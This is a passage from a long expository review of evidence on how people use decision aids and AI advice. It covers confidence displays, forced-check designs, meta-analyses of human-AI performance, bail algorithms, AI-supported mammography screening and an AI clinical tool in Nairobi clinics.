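Many aids could warn people about likely mistakes by showing a confidence figure with each answer. The figure is calibrated if it matches how often the aid is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers marked 90% are correct. But a calibrated figure doesn't always help people spot mistakes. For example, an aid might choose among several diagnoses in 1,000 cases, get 800 right, and show 80% every time. Its figure is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for the 200 wrong answers as for the 800 right ones.

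The other aid shows 95% confidence in 700 cases and 45% in 300. It is also calibrated, since it is right in 665 of the first group and 135 of the second. But 165 of its 200 mistakes are in the low-confidence group. A doctor who is right 70% of the time in both groups should follow the aid when it shows 95% and her own judgement when it shows 45%. She would then be right in 875 cases, compared with 800 if she always followed the aid.

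That gain depends on the doctor doing well where the aid does badly. If she gets only half of the low-confidence cases right, her total falls to 815. It also depends on the aid's confidence figures being accurate. If the aid showed 75% where it should show 45%, a doctor who believed it would always follow it and be right in only 800 cases.

There is little evidence that people use confidence figures well. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, included a confidence display in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, with an explanation, and identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. When the AI was uncertain, some participants also saw its confidence level. They did not do significantly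 better than participants who saw only the explanation, even when the suggestion was wrong. However, each participant saw only three wrong suggestions with a given display, so they had little chance to learn how reliable the figure was.

The fingerprint examiners ignored the similarity scores, but the doctors in the ear-infection study often followed misleading probabilities. In both studies the researchers had altered or invented the figures, so neither shows how experts would respond to figures that had proved accurate over time.

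Experts would struggle to check from their own cases whether an aid's confidence figures are accurate. Suppose a doctor has seen 20 cases in which the aid showed 95% confidence, and it was wrong in one of them. An aid that was really right only 85% of the time would make at most one error in about 18% of such sets of 20 cases. A hospital with thousands of records could check the calibration and correct the figures before doctors see them.

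### Making people commit or wait

Buçinca and colleagues also tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements to make people think harder. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

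One group in the meal experiment had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. The table combines these three designs and compares them with the two that showed the suggestion immediately.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced check |
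|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced checks reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people commit to an answer first over making them wait. For the full decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

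Overall accuracy barely changed because people also benefited less from good advice. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right. At those rates, forced checks raise average accuracy only if the aid is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. That is close to the 18% implied by Yan's experiment with trainee teachers, though both figures are rough. With a more accurate aid, forced checks would lower average accuracy, and the reason to use them would be to prevent harm from its rare mistakes.

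People may also dislike the extra step. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the designs that reduced over-reliance most received the worst ratings, but in the direct comparison, forced checks were rated only slightly worse. On five-point scales, people rated them as more complex (2.95, compared with 2.64), while ratings of trust and willingness to use the system fell by less than 0.2 points, which was not significant. The stronger evidence for the trade-off is that people who liked or trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. This could mean that people who trust AI follow it more, whatever the design.

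Forced checks may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the checks raised accuracy on the full decision from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Among the other participants, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. For the choice of ingredient alone, however, both groups gained about equally.

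Results from clinical tasks are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on ways to reduce anchoring on AI advice, cites a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues (2014) which found that cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce diagnostic bias.

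Several experiments described earlier also suggest that a check at the moment of decision does little to protect professionals. Prompts to verify automated information made no significant difference to airline pilots. Diagnosing every photograph before seeing any advice did not protect the doctors in the ear-infection study either, but they may have forgotten their first diagnoses, whereas participants in the meal experiment had just given their own answers.

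A pause can help only people able to find the right answer. The online workers found it for about half of the meals where the AI was wrong, and specialists may do better on cases within their field. But specialists often form a judgement as soon as they see a case, and when they do, an instruction to form one adds little.

### Training, accountability and pay

Telling people about automation bias seems to help less than letting them experience a failure. Training about the bias did not significantly reduce pilots' errors, and the doctors in Qazi's trial reasoned less accurately after faulty suggestions despite a 20-hour course on AI. In the life-support experiment, by contrast, students who had seen the aid fail early on were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty, so the experiment needs repeating. Airlines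 already use simulators for training and could easily include a failed recommendation. Trainees would probably trust the aid less for a while afterwards, and may also reject good advice during that time.

Accountability might make people check more because they expect to have to justify their decisions. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, cite Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as showing that people accountable for accuracy rely less on an aid and make fewer commission errors. The car-price experiment is consistent with this, since participants who assigned more responsibility to the AI abandoned more correct answers.

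What people are accountable for probably matters. If a hospital asks doctors to justify their decisions only when they override the aid, agreeing becomes the easier choice even when the aid is wrong. Requiring them to justify accepting advice as well as rejecting it would avoid this but add paperwork.

Paying people for accuracy also reduces over-reliance. In one of the maze experiments, with 114 participants, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned more. Marcoccia and colleagues tested pay in three of five experiments with a total of 3,132 members of the public. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always answer "I don't know". The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. When paid, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong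 one, and lost nothing for "I don't know".

The table shows the last experiment, in which 853 people took part and the AI's answer appeared automatically. The last row follows from the other two.

| | No AI, no pay | No AI, pay | AI, no pay | AI, pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |
| "I don't know" or no answer | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Wrong | 38% | 34% | 92% | 79% |

Pay doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the AI's advice, but they were still right only half as often as people without it. At these rates, people who saw the advice would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for people who had no AI. When participants could choose whether to ask for advice, pay made them ask less often, but they still asked on at least three quarters of the questions.

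People kept following the advice partly because they mistakenly believed the AI, not only because they were lazy. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people who had access to AI and were paid for accuracy rated their confidence in their answers at 73.5 out of 100 on average. When gains and losses are equal, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%, so people who felt that confident had good reason to answer. Paying people for accuracy can lead them to make more effort, but it does not give them information about whether an aid is reliable.

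Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that, and some leading models often answered most of the same questions correctly. The experiments also cannot show whether pay would make people reject good advice, because the AI gave hardly any.

Professionals should be less deferential than these participants, because they have much more at stake than 10 cents, including their reputation and other people's safety, and they usually know more about their cases than the participants knew about the films. But expertise protects them only where it applies to the case. Vinas and colleagues found that members of the public kept relying on a wrong AI classification of patients despite contrary evidence. The physicians in their later experiments, who knew nothing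 about the invented disease, did no better. A doctor faced with a rare condition may be in much the same position.

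## What pooled analyses find

Most of the experiments described so far are too small to settle much on their own. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Since one experiment may measure accuracy in per cent and another an error in minutes, researchers first convert each result into a common unit, a standardised effect size:

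g = (average with the aid − average in the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of people's scores

A g of 0.5 means that people with the aid score half a standard deviation higher on average than people without it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together, so they could test both for complementarity and for whether people did better with the AI than alone.

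| People with AI compared with... | Effect sizes | Pooled g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 370 | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
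| The better of the two, where people were stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

People clearly did better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This varied a lot. The pair outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone in 44% of the 315 results that measured accuracy on decision tasks.

Whether the people or the AI did better alone explains much of this variation, as the last two rows show. When people did better alone, the pair outperformed both, but when the AI did better alone, the pair did worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.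 In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

Part of the reversal may have a simpler explanation, which is that people tend to keep their own answer whether or not they are more accurate than the AI. Suppose they switch to the AI's answer in 50% of the cases where only the AI is right and in 10% of the cases where only they are right. If their errors are independent of the AI's, the joint-accuracy formula gives 92.2% when the person alone is right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, and 88.2% when those two figures are swapped. Compared with the stronger partner's 90%, the first result is a gain and the second a loss, even though people are equally good at judging the advice in both cases.

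The difference between decision and creation tasks is also hard to interpret. Decision tasks ask for a choice or a number, while creation tasks ask for open-ended work such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks was not significant, but it differed significantly from the loss on decision tasks (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creation tasks people supply the ideas and the AI fills in the routine parts. But human-AI pairs beat the AI by much more on creation tasks (1.07) than on decision tasks (0.22), while they beat people by similar amounts on both. So people were probably the stronger partner on most creation tasks, at least with the AI of that time, and this alone could explain the gain.

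Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, which fits the very small benefit of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis.

Probably only 135 of the 370 results (36%) come from experts. The published table attributes 235 results to experts and 164 to crowdworkers, members of the public who are paid to do small online tasks. These add up to more than 370, so the labels for experts and non-experts are probably swapped. The pooled loss was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. None of the experiments used an AI model released after June 2023, and 65 of the results came from experiments in which the researchers made up the AI's output.

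### The same pattern with generative AI

A newer analysis by the same researchers covers only generative AI, mainly language models and image generators. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

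This weakens one hopeful sign in the 2024 analysis, where the comparison with the better partner improved from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. That trend suggested that researchers were learning how to combine people and AI. If so, the improvement has not carried over to generative AI. But the second estimate rests on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the loss to −0.20.

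AI agents did nearly all the work of the newer analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each of three steps, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI system from another company checked random samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which full papers to include, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes it checked. However, the second system may make the same mistakes as the agents it was checking.

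Human-AI pairs performed better, relative to the stronger partner working alone, when they divided the work than when both worked on the whole task (p = 0.031). However, the 2024 analysis contained only three experiments that divided the work. In one, an AI classified the images on which its estimated reliability was higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. People alone were right 67% of the time, the AI alone 75% and the combination 84%. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote alone. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that dividing the work caused the gains.

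### Clinicians with newer systems

Meta-analyses restricted to clinicians address experts more directly, but they have far fewer studies to pool. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies, only two of which measured diagnostic accuracy in a way that could be combined. Clinicians with a language model were an estimated 1.59 times as likely to be right as those without one, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model helped.

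Scores for diagnosis and management, again from two studies, rose by 4.9 percentage points (interval 0.7 to 9.1). Wang and colleagues calculated that the result of a new study would probably fall between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. Language models improved the quality of clinical documents, but reported error rates suggest that about 26% to 36% of the documents contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using it did not always do better than the model.

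*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies on reading scans. Clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it, and correctly cleared 87% of healthy patients with AI and 82% without it. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have cancer, clinicians using AI would find 13 more cancers and raise 45 fewer false alarms. However, the review describes the overall difference as slight and not statistically significant, and the confidence intervals with and without AI overlap.

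A third analysis, *Telemedicine and artificial intelligence in family medicine practice*, pools three randomised trials and has a clearer result than the first two. AI roughly doubled the odds of a good result (odds ratio 2.1, interval 1.6 to 2.7), so a doctor who was right 60% of the time without AI would be right about 76% of the time with it. But this average is harder to interpret because it combines trials on detecting skin cancer, chest pain and screening for an irregular heartbeat, and it may not apply to any one of them.

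These reviews do not overturn the pattern in the larger analyses, and some recent individual experiments show it too. In *RareLens* (2026), for example, a language model for rare diseases substantially improved doctors' performance, but doctors using the model still did worse than the model alone.

### A 26% rise in errors

Pooling results for right and wrong advice into one average hides the effect of wrong advice. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a systematic review of 74 studies from health care and other fields, reports that wrong advice from clinical systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

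The 26% is a relative rise in errors, so its meaning depends on how often people err without the advice. It may not conflict with the mammography experiment, in which even the most experienced radiologists scored 37 points lower when the suggestion was wrong. In the ear-infection study, errors on the photographs with wrong advice rose from 59% to 75%, a relative increase of only 27%, even though participants had abandoned more than half of their correct answers. If doctors working alone were wrong in 80% of cases, wrong advice could raise the risk by at most 25%.

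The same increase in errors looks much larger in relative terms when people rarely err without an aid. The British breast-screening readers missed 29% of certain cancers without the aid and 61% with it, so their misses more than doubled. The mammography drop also looks larger because it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. A pooled figure combines experiments in which people followed wrong advice with others in which they mostly ignored it.

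The same result can be reported as different percentages, depending on which cases are counted. In an experiment for Goddard's doctoral thesis, 26 general practitioners (GPs) each chose prescriptions for 20 invented patients before and after seeing advice that was wrong 30% of the time. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases. If they did this only after wrong advice, they did it in about 17% of the cases with wrong advice. The GPs were right about half the time on their own, so they would have given up roughly a third of the correct answers that the advice contradicted.

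Goddard and colleagues concluded that automation bias seems to be "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields", as quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, reports only early evidence that relying on today's general-purpose AI tools encourages automation bias. The two conclusions are compatible, because evidence that pilots and doctors over-relied on older aids does not show how often people over-rely on a chatbot.

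### What the averages depend on

Researchers choose how often an aid is wrong, and this choice can change the average effect more than people's behaviour does. In Goddard's experiment, GPs' accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3% because, after seeing the advice, they changed 13.1% of their answers from wrong to right and 5.2% from right to wrong. If only 10% of the advice had been wrong, and the GPs had responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, accuracy would have risen by about 15 points instead of 8.

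The choice of tasks matters in the same way. In the 2024 analysis, the AI alone outperformed people alone in two thirds of the results. If people had been stronger in slightly more than half of them, the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out. The figure of −0.23 therefore partly reflects which tasks and AI systems researchers chose. A hospital would learn more by comparing the accuracy of its own doctors with that of the aid.

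Publication bias probably inflates the estimated benefit to people. If journals prefer positive results, small experiments get published mainly when they find large effects. Both analyses by Vaccaro's group show this pattern in the comparison with people alone, although small experiments can find larger effects for other reasons. Neither shows it clearly in the comparison with the better partner, where a preference for positive results would have made the loss look smaller. The loss may be somewhat exaggerated for a different reason. When the two partners are about equally good, chance partly determines which one scores higher in a given experiment, so the higher score tends to overstate that partner's ability.

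Standardising the results doesn't make them fully comparable either. Some experiments in the 2024 analysis estimated a person's accuracy from 15 images and others from as many as 500. Suppose people are right 75% of the time on average and their true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 percentage points is then a standardised effect of about 0.4 with 15 images and 0.9 with 500, because chance spreads the scores out more when there are fewer images.

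Even a reliable average would be a poor guide to AI's effect in a particular workplace. In the 2024 analysis, almost 94% of the variation in how much AI helped people came from real differences between results, and the rest came from chance in sampling participants. If the true effects follow a bell curve, this much variation implies that AI would make people perform worse in about one setting in six, despite an average benefit of 0.64.

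Within one experiment, gains for some people can also cancel out losses for others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, and work by Yu and colleagues in which AI helped some radiologists and harmed others unpredictably.

Researchers could avoid much of this by reporting how often advice leads people to correct a wrong answer and how often it leads them to abandon a right one, as *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) does. The physicians in that study corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice, and for every senior physician the corrections outweighed the harmful switches. With both rates from enough experiments, a meta-analysis could estimate an aid's effect at the error rate a hospital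 expects.

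## What happens when aids are used in real work

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew the right answer to every case. In real work, whether anyone learns the right answer often depends on the decision itself. If a risk assessment recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge jails him instead, nobody learns whether he would have missed his hearing or committed a crime.

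### The outcome that an override hides

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 defendants. The judge detains 120 of them and releases 880, of whom 132 (15%) miss a hearing or get arrested again. Following the algorithm would have led to a misconduct rate between 13.2%, if none of the 120 would have done either, and 25.2%, if all of them would have. Researchers cannot determine the true rate from the court's records, so they cannot tell from those records whether the judge's overrides improved on the algorithm.

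The outcome of release is unknown when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, but it can be observed when the judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained. Employers have a similar problem, because they never see how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. When they simply assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

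The judges worked rotating shifts, which allowed a much better estimate. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, chance largely decided which judge heard each case. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released many more than others. Suppose that judges who release 80% of defendants with low risk scores see misconduct from 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 15%. If the trend continues, releasing all of these defendants, as the algorithm recommends, would bring the rate to 16%.

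A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct than a stricter judge, even if both are equally good at telling who is risky. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a version of the algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Any remaining difference in misconduct depends on which defendants the judge chose to release.

### Which judges do better than the algorithm

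The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. At the same release rates, their decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better and so achieved complementarity. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

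These judges had about the same demographics, political affiliations and years of experience as the rest, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar in the data the algorithm used. The difference seems to come from how they used private information, meaning facts that the judge has and the algorithm does not use. For instance, a judge's report on a defendant might mention that he is homeless or that a court officer considers him a threat to a witness.

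To test this, the researchers built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the algorithm's data alone. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, which suggests that the additional facts helped them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, which is only weakly related to risk, and too little to the aggravating factors noted in the report. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

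The law allows judges at this stage to aim only at preventing misconduct, so a different aim is unlikely to explain the results. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent crimes. A stronger reason for caution is that the judges had little information. They usually decided from the written report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes. A doctor who examines the patient has much more information that the aid lacks, and might override it more successfully.

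The study also compares judges who saw the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone, so it does not show whether the advice improved their decisions. It estimates how many judges are skilled, but the figures for individual judges are too imprecise to show which ones, so a court could not use these results to decide who should be allowed to override the algorithm.

A trial that randomizes whether the judge sees the advice can answer the first of these questions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, developed methods for such a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial risk score. In the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seeing the assessment made little overall difference to judges' decisions. Even in a randomized trial, comparing misconduct rates would not be enough, because a judge can always reduce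 misconduct by jailing more people.

### Recommendations change what a mistake costs

Laboratory participants rarely get into trouble for a wrong answer. A judge may face public anger for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, but usually faces no criticism for jailing a harmless person. A recommendation can change how much blame the judge risks with each choice, even if it contains no new information.

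Kentucky provided a natural experiment, in which a real-world change created comparable groups without researchers arranging it. Judges there already saw a risk score for each defendant, and in June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations. *Algorithmic Help*, in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2023), reports that they received these only for cases below a cut-off score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that the judges' decisions changed although the risk predictions had not.

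The pilots in the icing study also responded differently to a command than to a status report, but they were short of time and the command did not include the diagnosis. The Kentucky judges still had the score along with the recommendation. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability for mistakes, since a judge who followed it could share the blame. The results fit this explanation but do not rule out others, such as judges treating the recommendation as a sign of what their colleagues consider normal.

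Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. This could happen even if every judge treated both groups alike. Suppose one judge grants lenient bail in 80% of cases with a given score and hears 80 white and 20 Black defendants, while another grants it in 40% and hears 20 white and 80 Black defendants. Overall, 72% of the white defendants and 48% of the Black defendants would get lenient bail.

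Elections also change judges' incentives. A second study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra deference probably protected the judges more than the public.

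Overrides are harder to call mistakes at sentencing, because judges may legitimately consider more than the risk of another crime. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when courts introduced risk assessments for sentencing, and found that judges did respond to them. In a talk on an early version of the research, Doleac (2019) reported that a score just above the cut-off for "low risk" raised the chance of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so the label itself probably caused the difference.

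But judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other goals. Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. An aid can therefore change many decisions without achieving its buyers' goals if the people using it have different ones.

### When the person knows something the aid does not

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some miscalculated scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong.

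This result is more hopeful than those from experiments in which researchers planted errors in advice to doctors. One likely reason is that the screeners heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a badly wrong score might have looked odd. The errors also came from faulty input data. If the algorithm had learned a wrong pattern from correct data, the scores might have looked more plausible. Resisting a wrong score does not prove that the final decision was right, because the county learns much less about children whose cases it does not investigate.

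Private information helped less in hiring. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied firms that gave managers the results of a job test but let them hire lower-ranked applicants anyway. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers who overrode the test more often ended up with worse hires. Meeting applicants gave managers information that the test didn't capture, but interviews can also mislead, because a charming applicant who will leave in three months can make as good an impression as one who will stay.

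Angelova and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether departures from medical guidelines are justified. Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. But Amy Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense. A rule that bans overrides would prevent both unjustified departures and sensible exceptions.

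### Breast screening with an aid that is seldom wrong

The strongest evidence that an aid improves routine work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

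The researchers followed the women for two years to find cancers that screening had missed. A cancer that appears between screening rounds is called an interval cancer. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, as Sánchez reports them.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
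| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The British eye-tracking study had raised the worry that radiologists would overlook cancers the AI failed to mark. In MASAI, such misses would have shown up as interval cancers, and there were 82 with AI and 93 without, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The university describes this as 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did show that the AI did not make interval cancers more than 20% more common, which is what it was designed to test.

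MASAI's results are consistent with those of the earlier experiments. Radiologists may still follow the AI when it is wrong, but it is wrong far less often in screening than in those experiments, and the gains from its correct advice outweigh the losses from its errors. MASAI can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of its sorting, which assigned two readers to the riskiest mammograms and may have left radiologists more time to read them.

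It is also uncertain how much the additional cancers matter. Screening with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Some would have grown and become harder to treat, while others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received unnecessary treatment.

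Hospitals cannot assume that every aid on the market is as accurate. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that predicts sepsis, before anyone tested it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could not easily notice these errors because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. An aid with that record would be wrong more often than the faulty ones in many experiments.

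### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. Its program, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell means there is advice the officer can open or ignore, and a red alert pops up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. AI Consult is a critiquing system like the one for blood-bank technologists, but it covers almost any complaint.

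One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent home an infant with a heart defect if she had not had the tool. She may be right, but one case cannot show what she would have done without it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to officers who were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which group they came from. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 55% without it and 48% with it.

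The raters saw only the notes, however, and the tool prompts officers to write better notes, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than in the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

A later trial, run from April to July 2025, was designed mainly to measure the effect on patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients seen with the tool and 2.0% of those seen without it.

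After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group, and at another only 90 of 675. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. That range rules out a large benefit, but a smaller one is possible and could be worthwhile, especially since the model cost about four cents per patient to run.

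Experts again rated the notes written with the tool as better, with about 1.7 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Better decisions may have had little effect on treatment failure because most patients in primary care recover within two weeks even with imperfect treatment.

The officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28%. Under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance, although some officers may have had reasons missing from the notes, such as a patient who could not pay for a test.

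Korom and colleagues describe several practical problems that would not show up in an experiment with written cases. An early version of the program checked the notes only when the patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. The program slowed down when many people used it at once, and when its threshold for alerts was too low, officers began to ignore the alerts.

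In the first month of the rollout, officers who saw the red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as officers whose alerts the system recorded but did not display. Penda then introduced coaching, named an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, and told each officer how they ranked in responding to alerts. The number of unresolved alerts fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason its effect on patients was so hard to detect. Ranking officers also carries a risk, because an officer judged by how many alerts they resolve has a reason to comply with incorrect alerts too.

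### Skill after months with an aid

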